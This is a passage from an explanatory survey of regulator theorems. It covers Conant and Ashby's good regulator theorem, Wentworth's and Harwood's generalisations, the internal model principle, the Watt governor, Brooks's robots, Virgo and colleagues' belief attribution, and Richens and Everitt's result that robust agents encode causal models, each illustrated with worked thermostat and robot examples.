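Low entropy can also be a poor measure of regulation. If outcome 0 in the first table is a comfortable room and outcome 1 is a house fire, the regulator that holds Z at 1 is just as optimal as the one that holds it at 0. In the theorem's defence, Thobani reports a reviewer's suggestion that Conant and Ashby may have thought the difficult part is confining the outcome to a narrow range, and that where the range should lie is a matter of choice. This is true of the first table, where a regulator that always causes a fire could always prevent one by shifting each action by one.

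Minimising entropy doesn't achieve the goal when the good outcome is harder to secure than the bad one. A reader of Wentworth's post imagined a city whose streets tend to fill with rubbish. Suppose that a cleaning crew keeps them clean on 90% of days, and that without a crew they are dirty every day. The entropy of the outcome is 0.47 bits with the crew and zero without it, so the optimal regulator is the constant policy of doing nothing.

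Wentworth replied that using entropy is acceptable because we can choose which variable's entropy the regulator minimises. We could attach a string of coin flips to each outcome, with longer strings for worse outcomes, and let Z be the outcome together with its string. Dirty streets would then add a lot of randomness to Z, so a regulator that minimised H(Z) would have a reason to avoid them. Another reader worked out that this doesn't reproduce the original preferences exactly, because the spread of the outcomes themselves also adds to the entropy. Wentworth also agreed that the 1970 proof doesn't cover this construction, because the proof requires R and S to determine Z completely and the coin flips break that condition.

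### What the theorem does offer

The proof has some practical value even as it stands. Conant and Ashby observe that a designer looking for the best regulator need only search among mappings from states to actions. The first table allows 4⁴ = 256 of these, but infinitely many regulators that use chance. If the probabilities of the states drift slowly, the result holds over any period in which they are roughly constant, although the best mapping may change between periods.

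The theorem also has more content if the regulator doesn't receive S directly. Suppose it receives a number X from 0 to 7, and S is the remainder when X is divided by 4. To hold Z at 0, the regulator must take the same action for 0 and 4, the same action for 1 and 5, and so on. Its action therefore depends only on S. Wentworth thinks Conant and Ashby intended this setup, and confirms that their proof works for it as long as X determines S.

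But the result is still about behaviour. A regulator with a stored list of eight actions, one for each value of X, would satisfy it without ever computing S. Wentworth describes the result as an equivalence, in which the regulator acts as it would if it first worked out S and then chose its action from S alone.

### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth strengthens the theorem in two stages. The first lets the regulator be uncertain about S and replaces low entropy with high expected utility. Suppose the regulator receives X, which is only a clue to the state. If it takes action r after receiving clue x, its expected utility is

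Σ P(s | x) P(z | r, s) u(z),

summed over all states s and outcomes z, where u(z) is the value of outcome z. The clue appears only in P(s | x), the *posterior distribution* of S, which gives the probability of each state in light of the clue. Two clues with the same posterior therefore pose exactly the same problem and have the same best actions. An optimal regulator with no needless variation is a function of the posterior. This version handles uncertainty, but it still only describes behaviour, and the closed valve still satisfies it.

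The second stage adds memory. The regulator receives X, stores a summary M, and then loses access to X. Later it receives Y, which specifies its task, and must choose its action from M and Y alone.

For example, suppose four cleaners work equally often in a building, and each leaves a robot's charger in either the hall or the study. In the morning the robot sees which cleaner is on duty, and in the evening, when the cleaner has gone, it receives one of two tasks. In the search task it picks one room to look in and succeeds if the charger is there. In the gamble task it can look in the hall, which gains 1 point if the charger is there and loses 3 if it isn't, or call for help, which scores 0. If p is the probability that the charger is in the hall, looking there scores p − 3(1 − p) on average, which is better than calling for help only when p is above 0.75.

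| Cleaner on duty (X) | Chance that the charger is in the hall | Best action in the search task | Best action in the gamble task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | Hall | Hall |
| Ben | 0.9 | Hall | Hall |
| Carla | 0.6 | Hall | Call for help |
| Dev | 0.2 | Study | Call for help |

If the robot knows that it will only ever get the search task, it needs to remember only whether Dev was on duty. This memory has an entropy of 0.81 bits. If either task might come up, it also has to distinguish Carla from Ana and Ben, because the gamble task requires a different action for her, so it needs three memory states and 1.5 bits. It never needs to distinguish Ana from Ben, so remembering the cleaner's name, which takes 2 bits, would store more than it needs. The smallest sufficient memory has one state for each different posterior.

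The theorem generalises this example under four conditions. The regulator must maximise expected utility. Information must arrive in at least two stages, so that the regulator has to store some of it. The regulator must store as little as it can while still deciding optimally. The tasks must be varied enough that any two clues giving different posterior distributions of S have different best actions in at least one possible task. When all four conditions hold, M takes the same value for two clues if and only if they give the same posterior distribution.

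The proof has two halves. If two clues have the same posterior, the regulator faces the same problem after both, whatever the task. The same strategy is therefore best, so the smallest M doesn't distinguish the two clues. If two clues have different posteriors, some task calls for different actions. The regulator chooses its actions using only M and Y, and Y could be the same in both cases, so M must differ. Wentworth first assumes that there is only one optimal strategy. The result also holds without this assumption, but the proof is longer.

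### Which assumption does the work

Removing each condition from the example shows what it contributes. If the robot doesn't have to be optimal, it can remember nothing, search the hall every evening and find the charger 65% of the time. If the cleaner is still there in the evening, the robot can act on what it sees and needs no memory. If the robot doesn't have to keep its memory small, it can store the name "Ana" and never group Ana with Ben. If only the search task can come up, the robot can forget the difference between a 90% chance and a 60% chance. If every task is like the valve, with one action that is always best, the robot needs no memory.

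So the variety of tasks forces the regulator to store information, and the limit on storage keeps irrelevant detail out. The result depends mostly on the variety condition, which is close to the conclusion. The condition is that any two different posteriors call for different actions in some task, and the conclusion is that an optimal regulator's memory must distinguish them. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, a LessWrong post by a graduate student, argues that results of this kind are corollaries of a simpler fact that Wentworth had already proved, the minimal map theorem, by which the smallest summary of X that keeps everything relevant to S is equivalent to the posterior. Wentworth replied that he fully endorsed this view of the original good regulator theorem and somewhat endorsed it for his own version.

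The assumption still has to be checked against real systems, and it is more informative about them than anything in the 1970 paper. The theorem gives no reason to expect a detailed memory in a vacuum cleaner with one job in one house, because it faces little variety. A system that must be ready for almost any request faces much more. The condition doesn't require a separate task for every pair of clues. In the example, two tasks are enough to separate three posteriors.

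The repaired theorem does apply to the regulator's internal state, because the regulator stores M, but it establishes only limited facts about M. The robot could label its three memory states 1, 2 and 3, without storing the number 0.9 anywhere, and choose its action from a table with six entries, one for each combination of label and task. This counts as storing the posterior because the labels and posteriors correspond one to one. One reader of the post argued that M alone doesn't determine the posterior and has to be considered together with the agent's strategy. The example supports this. An outsider can learn nothing from label 1 alone, but if they also see that the robot takes the gamble whenever it has stored label 1, they can infer that the chance is above 0.75. Label 2 must stand for a chance between 0.5 and 0.75, because the robot then searches the hall but refuses the gamble. More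 tasks would narrow these ranges.

M also represents only the state, not the effects of the robot's actions. Any knowledge the robot has of those effects lies in the rule that turns M and Y into an action, and the theorem doesn't constrain how that rule works. A regulator could satisfy the theorem without predicting anything or comparing options. Nayebi's 2026 result on memory, described in the first section, has a similar form but allows the agent to make some mistakes.

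Some readers applied the theorem to neural networks. They treated the training data as X, the network's weights as M, and each new input, which sets the task, as Y. The weights have to store any information from the training data that might be needed later, so a network trained on a wide range of tasks should end up storing a lot of information about the world. One reader concluded that such networks will build, remember and use internal models. Wentworth agreed with the outline, but warned that applying the theorem to any particular network would require carefully matching its parts to the variables. The theorem also covers only perfect regulators that store the minimum information, whereas trained networks make errors and nothing forces them to store the minimum. It gives no estimate of how much of its conclusion holds for regulators that fall slightly short.

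### Harwood's generalisation

Wentworth's first-stage repair had replaced entropy with expected utility, and he left open whether the result would hold for entropy when the regulator has only a clue to S. Utility is easier because the regulator can choose the best action for each clue separately. With entropy, the best response to one clue depends on the outcomes that follow the others. Suppose that on Dev's days the robot is bound to fail. If it could also guarantee failure on every other day, the outcome would never vary and H(Z) would be zero, whereas succeeding on Ana's days would raise it.

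*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Alfred Harwood, 2025) proves that the result holds when the regulator receives only X, where X may leave S uncertain and chance may affect the outcome even once R and S are fixed. A regulator that achieves the lowest possible H(Z) without needless randomness is a function of X, and it takes different actions for two values of X only if they give different posterior distributions of S.

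The proof replaces the 1970 lemma with a more general property of entropy. Suppose that after some clue the regulator chooses between two actions, taking the first with probability p. Let A be the overall distribution of outcomes if it always took the first action after that clue, and B the distribution if it always took the second. The actual distribution is the mixture pA + (1 − p)B. Entropy is *concave*, meaning that a mixture has at least as much entropy as the weighted average of its parts, and strictly more if the parts differ. So if A and B differ, the lowest entropy occurs at p = 0 or p = 1, and the regulator does best by always taking the same action after that clue. If A and B are the same, randomising makes no difference and counts as needless.

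The same argument shows why clues with equal posteriors need equal actions. Suppose only Ana and Ben work in the building, equally often, and the robot only ever gets the search task. If it searches the hall on Ana's days and the study on Ben's, it finds the charger half the time, and the entropy is 1 bit. If it searches the hall every day, it succeeds 90% of the time and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. The entropy is also 0.47 bits if it searches the study every day and fails 90% of the time. The theorem requires the robot to treat Ana and Ben alike, but either way of doing so satisfies it.

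Harwood therefore removes three restrictions from the original theorem: perfect knowledge of S, an outcome that R and S fix completely, and the assumption that only one distribution of outcomes achieves the lowest entropy. Conant and Ashby made the third assumption to shorten their proof, and the first table in this section violates it, since Z can settle on any of four values. Because the outcome can now involve chance, the theorem also covers Wentworth's coin-flip construction. Harwood says explicitly that the generalisation does not strengthen the notion of a model. A good regulator may still be a constant function. The theorem concerns the regulator's input-output behaviour, and implies nothing about its internal structure except that it must be able to produce that behaviour.

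*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) uses no probability distribution over states. It treats the world and the regulator as two computer programs that exchange symbols for a fixed number of steps. Regulation is good if the resulting record has a short description, meaning that a short program could print it, and if this description is shorter than the one for the record the world produces with the regulator switched off. A temperature log that reads 20 degrees every minute for a year has a much shorter description than one that wanders. Description length applies to a single run, whereas entropy is a property of a distribution of outcomes.

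By contrast, in the set-ups that Conant and Ashby, Wentworth and Harwood analyse, the regulator does not observe its own results. A commenter on Harwood's post asked for a practical example and objected that the set-up has no time in it, that the regulator never learns the outcome, and that the outcome never affects the system. Harwood answered that it is a toy model, interesting for what it shows about optimisation and not for building better thermostats. Conant and Ashby had considered feedback. They described the centre in a cow's brain that generates heat once the blood has cooled, and judged this type of regulation inferior because an error has to occur before the animal can correct it. They said the theorem covers this case too, but in their diagram the regulator still gets its information from S, whereas an ordinary room thermostat gets it from the room temperature, which is the outcome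 itself.

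## Control theory's internal model principle, and regulators with no visible model

In 1976 Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved the *internal model principle*, which applies to regulators that, like the thermostat, get their information from the outcome. If such a regulator holds the error at exactly zero despite small changes in the equipment it controls, it must contain a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbance.

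The *plant* is the thing being controlled, such as a room with an air conditioner. The *controller* is the device that sets the plant's input, and a *disturbance* is an outside influence that pushes the plant away from its target. A moving target poses the same problem as a disturbance, and engineers call the process that generates either one the *exosystem*.

### A room with a constant source of heat

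Let x be the number of degrees by which a room exceeds its target temperature. A computer in the room gives off a constant amount of heat d, and the air conditioner contributes u, which is negative when it cools. Then

x' = −x + u + d,

where x' is the rate at which x changes. The term −x reflects the heat that an overheated room loses through its walls. With d = 1 and the air conditioner off, x settles at 1.

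A simple controller cools in proportion to the error, say u = −9x. Then x' = −10x + 1, and the error settles at 0.1. A stronger response, u = −99x, reduces it to 0.01, but no response of this kind reduces it to zero, because at zero error the controller would stop cooling and the computer would warm the room again.

An *integrator*, a variable z that accumulates the error over time, can remove the error. Let z' = 9x and u = −9x − z. As long as the room is too warm, z grows and adds to the cooling. The system can settle only when x = 0, and then the equation for the room requires z = d = 1. The controller now cools by exactly as much as the computer heats, even though the error is zero.

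The integrator is the copy that the principle requires, and what it copies is the rule by which the disturbance changes. A constant disturbance obeys the equation d' = 0, and once the error is zero the integrator obeys the same equation, z' = 0. The designer doesn't have to know how much heat the computer gives off, because the early errors set z to the right value.

A controller without an integrator can also reach zero error if someone tunes it exactly. Suppose a sensor measures the computer's heat directly, and the controller sets u = −d. Then x' = −x, and the error goes to zero whatever d is. But this relies on one unit of cooling offsetting exactly one unit of heat. If the air conditioner wears down to 80% of its strength, the equation becomes x' = −x + 0.8u + d, and the same controller leaves an error of 0.2d.

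| Controller | Error, air conditioner at full strength | Error, air conditioner at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| u = −9x | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| u = −d | 0 | 0.2 |
| u = −9x − z, with z' = 9x | 0 | 0 |

When the air conditioner weakens, the integrator in the last row climbs from 1 to 1.25. An integrator is unavoidable here. To keep the error at zero, a controller must go on cooling by 1 unit in one case and by 1.25 in the other. Neither the sensor reading nor the current error distinguishes the two cases, since d is 1 and the error is 0 in both. Only past errors could have supplied the right value, and the controller must hold that value with no further input. It therefore needs a part that obeys z' = 0 when its input is zero, as an integrator does.

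A different kind of disturbance requires a different internal copy. Suppose the heat rises and falls as sin 2t. With u = −9x the error swings by about 0.098 to either side of zero, and adding the integrator only reduces this to 0.097. To remove the error, the controller needs a part that oscillates at the same rate as the heat, such as two variables with p' = q and q' = −4p + 10x, and the rule u = −9x − q. Once the error is zero, p and q keep oscillating without any input, and the −q term cancels the heat.

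### The principle without linear equations

Francis and Wonham proved the principle for linear systems whose equations don't change over time, and extended it to mildly nonlinear ones with constant disturbances. In *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (2018), Wonham derives a version that uses only sets and functions.

Suppose a traffic signal repeats the sequence red, green, red, amber, and a second signal must always show the same colour. The second signal receives a message only when the colours differ. While they match, its next state can depend only on its present state, so it stays matched only if it steps through the sequence by itself. It needs four internal states, although it shows three colours, because with a single state for red it would always change to the same colour after red and be wrong every other time.

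The general proof has the same form. Wonham assumes that the whole system always settles into a pattern that the exosystem determines, that the error is then zero, and that whenever the error is zero, the controller's next state depends only on its current one. If two exosystem states corresponded to the same controller state, the controller would be in the same state for both at every later step. Wonham's last assumption, *detectability*, rules out two exosystem states that always give the same controller state. Each exosystem state therefore has its own controller state, and the controller's states follow one another as the exosystem's do. If detectability fails, the controller copies only the differences between exosystem states that affect its own state. The permanently closed valve from the last section copies a world with one state.

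In a second result, Wonham derives the controller's reliance on error from robustness. The controller must keep the error at zero under every change from a set rich enough to move the plant and the exosystem through all their possible states. A controller that succeeds under all these changes can't depend on those states, so it must run by itself while the error is zero. The richness of the set is a strong assumption, since the changes in a real plant may be few and small.

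### What the principle leaves out

*The Internal Model Principle*, an explanatory post on the Alignment Forum, discusses whether the principle is a selection theorem that could help with the agent-structure problem. The principle has the right form, and it goes further than the good regulator theorem because a constant or arbitrary function fails its performance test unless the exosystem is equally simple.

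But a controller that leaves an error of even 0.1 fails this test, and the principle implies nothing about what is inside such a controller. The copy also protects against changes in the plant but not in the pattern of the disturbance. If the heat in the oscillating example speeds up from sin 2t to sin 2.2t, the copy no longer matches it, and an error of about 0.04 returns.

The copy is also less than a world model as earlier sections use the term. It describes a process that the controller cannot influence, and Wonham compares their relationship to an orchestra playing to an attentive but passive audience. The copy contains no probabilities for the outcomes of each action. An integrator doesn't compare plans either, and the designer supplies its goal by deciding which temperature counts as zero error. Wonham calls what the principle describes a primitive "intelligence", and leaves open the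 questions of adaptation, learning and problem-solving.

### The Watt governor

The Watt governor, the most famous example of regulation without a model, is a kind of controller that the internal model principle doesn't cover. It regulated the speed of steam engines using a spindle, turned by the engine, with two weighted arms on hinges. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. When it slows down, they drop and open the valve.

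In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor to argue that minds might not work by manipulating representations. A computational design would have one module to measure the engine's speed and another to calculate and make the valve adjustment. The governor has no such modules. Its arms and the engine respond to each other at the same time, and van Gelder saw no separate steps that could count as computation. He claimed only that some thinking might work in a similar way.

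*Homeostasis and Causal Control* (Weinberger, 2025) shows that the governor doesn't keep the engine at a constant speed, although many accounts say it does. The governor responds in proportion to the error, as in the rule u = −9x. Suppose the steam delivers 100 units of turning force at 60 revolutions per minute, and 20 more for each revolution per minute that the engine loses. If someone connects another loom that needs 10 units, the engine slows to 59.5 and stays there.

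The governor needs this error. The angle of its arms both measures the engine's speed and sets the valve, so the valve can't admit more steam unless the speed changes. If an outside motor held the engine at exactly 60 revolutions per minute, the arms would stay still and the steam supply would no longer respond to the load from the looms. Weinberger therefore describes the governor as using speed to match steam to load.

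This explains how a regulator can work without a copy of the disturbance. In the room with u = −9x, the error settles at a tenth of the disturbance, so the room's temperature shows how much heat the computer gives off. An integrator stores that information in the controller instead, so the room can settle at its target temperature. According to Weinberger, engineers didn't build controllers that could hold a quantity constant in this way until the 1920s. Such controllers also have to keep track of the deviation from the desired speed, whereas nothing in the governor corresponds to a desired speed.

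Whether the governor contains a representation of some other kind is still in dispute. William Bechtel replied to van Gelder in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), and held that the angle of the arms represents the speed of the engine. The equation for the arms partly supports him. If θ is their angle from the vertical, l their length, g the strength of gravity, ω the speed of the spindle and r the friction, then

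θ'' = ω² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ'.

When the arm angle θ is constant, cos θ = g/(lω²). Arms 30 centimetres long hang at about 53 degrees at 70 revolutions per minute and at about 62 degrees at 80, so an observer could read the speed from the angle. While the speed is changing, however, the arms lag behind, and the same angle can occur at different speeds. Van Gelder thought the continual mutual influence between arm angle and engine speed was too intricate to be called "representation".

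Even on Bechtel's reading, the arms carry only a state representation, because nothing in them predicts what would happen if the valve opened further.

### Robots that use the world as their own model

A similar argument had appeared in robotics a few years earlier. In the 1980s, most mobile robots built an internal map from sensor readings, planned a route on it and then moved. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) described robots with no central map or planner. Each ran several simple control systems in parallel, all connected directly to sensors and motors, and the robots operated unsupervised in ordinary offices.

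In one of these robots, the lowest layer steered away from obstacles. A second layer made the robot wander when nothing was in its way, and a third picked out distant places and tried to reach them. No layer had a complete description of the room. Brooks advised using the world as its own model, by looking again when information is needed instead of consulting a stored copy. He thought representation was the wrong concept for building the bulk of an intelligent system, and that representations appear only in the mind of an observer.

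Researchers in *artificial life*, who build simple simulated or physical creatures to study how living things behave, have produced many similar examples. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described imaginary vehicles with no memory and two light sensors, each wired to the motor on the opposite side. Light from the left speeds up the right wheel, so the vehicle turns left and drives towards the lamp. Randall Beer used simulated evolution to design agents that had to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. He didn't specify how they should tell the two apart, and they did it partly by moving back and forth beneath the object before catching or avoiding it.

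The room example suggests when this approach can work. A Braitenberg vehicle can do without memory because the light reaches its sensors whenever it has to steer. But once the worn air conditioner's error is zero, no sensor reading indicates how much cooling the room needs, and looking again doesn't help. Brooks's third layer faced a mild version of this problem. To correct the robot's course after the lowest layer had steered it around an obstacle, the third layer needed some record of how far the robot had strayed. Brooks could accept such a record because he objected to central descriptions of the world, not to every stored number.

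Rapaport raises a different objection in his notes on Brooks's paper, arguing that memory, reasoning and taking advice all need concepts and therefore representations. This objection does not apply to Brooks's office robots, but it casts doubt on how far one could extend them. Brooks had limited his claim to the bulkiest parts of an intelligent system.

### Beliefs that an observer can assign

Virgo and colleagues' theorem, introduced in the first section, was a response to these examples. Artificial-life agents often have no visible model, which seems to contradict Conant and Ashby's theorem. Virgo and colleagues wanted a theorem that would cover such agents, including those that can sense only part of their surroundings, without extra assumptions.

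They describe an agent and its environment as two machines that run in step. The agent has internal states, a rule that gives an action for each state, and a rule that gives its next state from its current state and a sensor reading. At each step the agent acts, the environment changes and produces a reading, and the agent's state changes in response. The process involves no chance, so the states of the agent and the environment together determine everything that follows.

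An observer then decides which combinations of agent state and environment state are acceptable, and these form the *good set*. The criterion can concern the environment, such as the temperature of a room, or the agent itself, such as an animal's body temperature. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a group of combinations that the agent and environment never leave once they enter it. Virgo and colleagues call this group a *regulating set*. A good regulator can therefore still fail if it and its environment start outside this set.

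A thermostat is a small example. It has two states, on and off. The room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The sensor reports "low" at 19 degrees or below, "high" at 22 or above, and "middle" in between. The thermostat switches on at "low", off at "high", and otherwise stays as it is. Suppose that 19 to 22 degrees is acceptable. If the thermostat is on at 22, the room reaches 23, and if it is off at 19, the room falls to 18, so both combinations lead out of the good set. The other six combinations of temperature and thermostat state form a regulating set, and the system cycles through them.

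| Thermostat's state | Temperatures in the regulating set | If the next reading is "middle" | If the reading signals a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 19, 20, 21 | 20 or 21, stays on | 22 ("high"), switches off |
| Off | 20, 21, 22 | 20 or 21, stays off | 19 ("low"), switches on |

The second column also gives the belief that the observer assigns to each state. When the thermostat is on, the observer interprets it as believing that the room is at 19, 20 or 21 degrees. A careful person with that belief who knew that the heater was on would expect 20, 21 or 22 next. After a "high" reading, they would conclude that it is 22, which the belief assigned to "off" includes. After a "middle" reading, they would conclude that it is 20 or 21. The belief assigned to "on" includes both, but it also includes 19, which the person would have ruled out. The consistency condition from the first section permits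 this loss of information.

In general, the belief for an agent state x is the set of all environment states y such that the pair (x, y) is in the regulating set. The proof consists largely of noticing that the regulating set has no exits exactly when the beliefs are consistent. The set has no exits if every pair in it leads to another pair in it. The beliefs are consistent if every environment state that the agent is supposed to consider possible leads to one that its next belief includes. The observer can also read a goal from the good set, as the temperatures that are acceptable in each agent state. An agent is therefore a good regulator if and only if an observer can interpret it as having consistent beliefs that always imply that the goal is met.

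If the observer accepted 18 to 23 degrees, the largest regulating set would allow 18 to 22 for "on" and 19 to 23 for "off", and the same thermostat would have vaguer beliefs. The observer can also choose a room other than the real one, and interpret the thermostat as having a model of that room if it would regulate it.

The beliefs don't have to vary, so they can be as trivial as those of the doorstop in the first section. Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose internal state changes with every clue and whose actions depend on what the clues have ruled out. They think many systems lie between these extremes, but they have no measure of where a given system falls. Their result covers only deterministic systems that run in discrete steps, and they don't think it is obvious how to extend it to systems that involve chance.

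### Whether this answers Brooks

Virgo and colleagues largely agree with Brooks about where models are. Brooks placed representations in the eye of the observer, and Virgo and colleagues hold that an observer imposes the model from outside. They also reject Conant and Ashby's advice that a designer must begin by building a model, so their theorem gives Brooks no reason to build his robots differently.

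Virgo and colleagues add a constraint missing from Brooks's remark, which is that an observer can't assign whatever beliefs they like. If an observer took the thermostat's "on" state to mean "the room is at exactly 19 degrees", that interpretation would fail one step later, when the room is at 20 and the thermostat is still on. They regard the patterns that make an interpretation possible as real properties of the system, even though the observer chooses whether to interpret it.

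This is still a weak answer to the question of what is inside an agent. The theorem covers every good regulator, so no robot that regulates well could be a counterexample. For the same reason, it doesn't help distinguish between a robot that reasons from evidence and one that works by a simple passive mechanism. The attributed beliefs follow from the fact that the system regulates, so they can't be independent evidence of how it does so.

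The integrator is better evidence against a general claim that regulators can do without internal models, because an experimenter can show that its stored value matters. Suppose the room has settled with z = 1, and someone resets z to zero. The air conditioner stops, and the error rises to about 0.08, then fades as z climbs back to 1. The thermostat passes a similar test, since switching it on by hand at 22 degrees sends the room to 23. The test can't be run on a doorstop, because it has no internal state to alter.

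## Robustness to distribution shift and causal models

A thermostat regulates a room's temperature only as long as its wiring stays the same. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes one that has been rewired to control an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room cools, the thermostat increases its output, which makes the room even colder. An agent that kept succeeding after any such change would seem to need some record of what each part of its environment does.

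In 2024, Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent performs well under a large enough set of distribution shifts, an outsider can recover an approximate causal model of its environment from its policy. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains that to control its reward whatever happens, the agent has to allow for everything that directly affects the reward, then for everything that affects those things, and so on back through the environment.

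### Causes, correlations and interventions

Suppose a robot has to find its charger each morning, and the charger is in either the hall or the study. A cleaner visits on half of all nights. The charger is in the hall on 90% of mornings after a visit and on 20% of other mornings. Let X be 1 if the cleaner came and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 if the charger is in the hall and 0 if it is in the study.

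Two explanations fit these figures. Either the cleaner moves the charger, or a caretaker moves it and calls the cleaner mostly when it is in the hall. A record of a thousand nights would look the same either way. But if the manager locks the cleaner out, the chance of finding the charger in the hall drops to 0.2 under the first explanation and stays at 0.55, the average over all mornings, under the second.

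A *causal Bayesian network* records which story is true in a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, with no loops. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of its direct causes, or *parents*. In the first story, the arrow runs from X to Y, and the probability of any outcome is P(x) × P(y | x). The probability that the cleaner comes and the charger ends up in the hall is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. An *intervention* replaces one variable's table and leaves the others alone. The simplest type forces a variable to take one value, for example X = 0, written do(X = 0).

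Richens and Everitt use a slightly broader class, *local interventions*, which change a variable's value by a rule that depends on no other variable. For example, moving the charger every morning from whichever room it is in to the other one is a local intervention. They leave out more general changes because some make sense only if we already know the graph. For instance, nobody can make the charger's position depend on the cleaner's visit if the visit already depends on the charger's position, because the arrows would form a loop.

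A *mixture* of interventions picks one at random with fixed probabilities. The manager might roll a die, send the cleaner in on a 1 to 4, and otherwise put the charger in the study herself. By mixing interventions that set every variable at once, she could produce any probability distribution over the variables.

### What the theorem assumes

Richens and Everitt describe a decision problem by adding two nodes to the network, one for the agent's decision and one for its reward, which they call utility. *Proof Explained for Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a LessWrong post, notes that these nodes differ from ordinary variables because the reward is a fixed function of its parents and the decision has no probabilities until the agent chooses a policy. The robot's decision is which room to search, and its reward is 1 if the charger is there and 0 if not. It sees neither the cleaner nor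 the charger before it chooses.

The theorem applies only to tasks in which the decision does not affect any part of the environment that influences the reward. Richens and Everitt call such tasks *unmediated*. Searching the hall does not move the charger, so the robot's task qualifies, as do ordinary classification and prediction. The theorem does not cover the light-following robot of the first section, because its actions determine where it will be.

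The best policy must also depend on the environment's probabilities, which excludes the closed valve. For unmediated tasks, this condition implies that no single decision is best in every state of the world. The robot's task meets the condition because the hall is the best choice on some mornings and the study on others.

The result holds for almost all environments, meaning that if we drew an environment's probabilities and rewards at random from any smooth distribution, the chance of hitting an exception would be zero. The exceptions require these numbers to satisfy a polynomial equation exactly. For example, this happens when one variable affects only the spread of another, and the expected reward depends only on that other variable's average.

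Finally, the agent knows which shift has occurred. Richens and Everitt argue that this makes their conclusion stronger. An agent that copes without this information could also cope with it, by ignoring it, so coping without it requires at least as much knowledge. The argument is valid, but it applies only to agents that can cope with unannounced shifts. The charger-hunting robot cannot, whatever it knows, because it sees nothing before it chooses and so cannot tell whether to go to the hall, as it should when the cleaner is forced to visit, or to the study, as it should when the door is locked.

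Richens and Everitt assume that the outsider knows the reward function and has a list of the variables, including every common cause. They also assume that the outsider knows what the agent would do under every mixture of local interventions, and under shifts that hide some observations from the agent.

Under these assumptions, the choices of an agent that is optimal under every shift exactly determine the graph and all the probabilities for every variable that influences the reward, including variables that do so only by informing the agent's choices. For example, a symptom may have no effect of its own on a patient's recovery, but if the doctor uses it to choose a treatment, it is part of the recovered model. Variables that neither affect the reward nor inform the agent cannot be recovered. If the cleaner also empties the bins and the robot never looks at them, we cannot learn anything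 about the bins from the robot's choices.

### The mixture at which the robot switches rooms

Now suppose the outsider knows the robot's reward but doesn't know any of the probabilities or whether the cleaner moves the charger. The outsider tells the robot that the manager has sent the cleaner in, and the robot searches the hall. The outsider then describes mixtures in which, with probability w, the manager puts the charger in the study instead. The chance that the charger is in the hall is 0.9 × (1 − w). An optimal robot searches the hall while this chance is above one half and switches to the study once it falls below.

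The outsider also runs the opposite series. The manager locks the cleaner out, and with probability w she puts the charger in the hall herself. The chance that it is in the hall is 0.2 × (1 − w) + w.

| w | Cleaner sent in, or charger put in the study | Best room | Cleaner locked out, or charger put in the hall | Best room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | Hall | 0.20 | Study |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | Hall | 0.36 | Study |
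| 0.4 | 0.54 | Hall | 0.52 | Hall |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | Study | 0.60 | Hall |

In the series that starts with the cleaner sent in, the robot switches at w = 4/9. The two rooms must be equally good at that point, so the outsider can write p × (1 − 4/9) = 1/2, where p is the unknown chance that the charger is in the hall after a forced visit. This gives p = 0.9. In the opposite series the robot switches at w = 3/8, and the equation p × (1 − 3/8) + 3/8 = 1/2 gives p = 0.2. Forcing X to different values changes Y, so the outsider has learned that X causes Y, meaning that the cleaner moves the charger. Y does not cause X, because the graph has no loops.

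One more switching point completes the model. If the manager leaves the cleaner's schedule alone and puts the charger in the study with probability w, the robot switches at w = 1/11, which gives a chance of 0.55 for an ordinary morning. The outsider already knows that the chance is 0.9 with a visit and 0.2 without one. Since 0.55 is halfway between them, the cleaner must come on half of all nights. The general proof works back from the reward in the same way. At each step the outsider sets every variable off the path to the reward to a fixed value, which leaves one unknown probability, and finds that probability from one switching point.

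Richens and Everitt locate a switching point by drawing many values of w at random and counting how often the agent makes each choice. When w is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the robot in the first series searches the hall in 4/9 of the draws. The outsider never sees the cleaner, the charger or the robot's score. Richens and Everitt find it surprising that a single choice per shift reveals so much, including how hidden variables affect one another.

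As with the lookup table in the first section, the robot's choices do not show that the model exists inside it, and Levine notes that the theorem does not address this point. Richens and Everitt formally state that the policy is *informationally equivalent* to a causal model, meaning that anyone who has the policy can answer every question they could answer with the model. They also say the agent has "learned" the model, which is true only in the sense that its policy contains the information.

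### Agents that make mistakes

Few real agents are optimal under every shift, so Richens and Everitt also consider agents whose absolute regret is at most δ under every mixture of local interventions. The probabilities that the outsider recovers then contain errors that grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. If δ is large, the theorem guarantees nothing, since even an agent that chooses at random meets a loose enough limit.

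Suppose the robot's regret is at most 0.1. The regret of searching the worse room is the difference between the two rooms' chances, so the robot may search the worse room whenever the chance for the hall is between 0.45 and 0.55. In the series that starts with a forced visit, it could switch anywhere between w = 0.39 and w = 0.5, and the outsider's estimate of the 0.9 would be between 0.82 and 1. In the opposite series, the estimate of the 0.2 would be between 0.11 and 0.27. The outsider can still be certain that the cleaner affects the charger, because errors of this size could not produce so large a gap. The procedure never adds a false cause, but it can miss a weak one. If a visit raised the chance only from 0.20 to 0.25, the errors could hide the difference, and the outsider would leave out the arrow.

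Richens and Everitt tested this on 1,000 environments. Each had two hidden yes-or-no variables, one causing the other, with the direction, probabilities and rewards chosen at random. The simulated agent had two decisions, and it picked between them at random whenever the worse one was within the regret limit. Even when the limit was 30% of the difference in expected reward between the two decisions before any shift, the procedure found the right direction of causation in about 90% of environments, compared with half for guessing. The errors appeared to grow more slowly than the regret. In a few runs, sampling error led to impossible probabilities, and Richens and Everitt replaced those results with random guesses.

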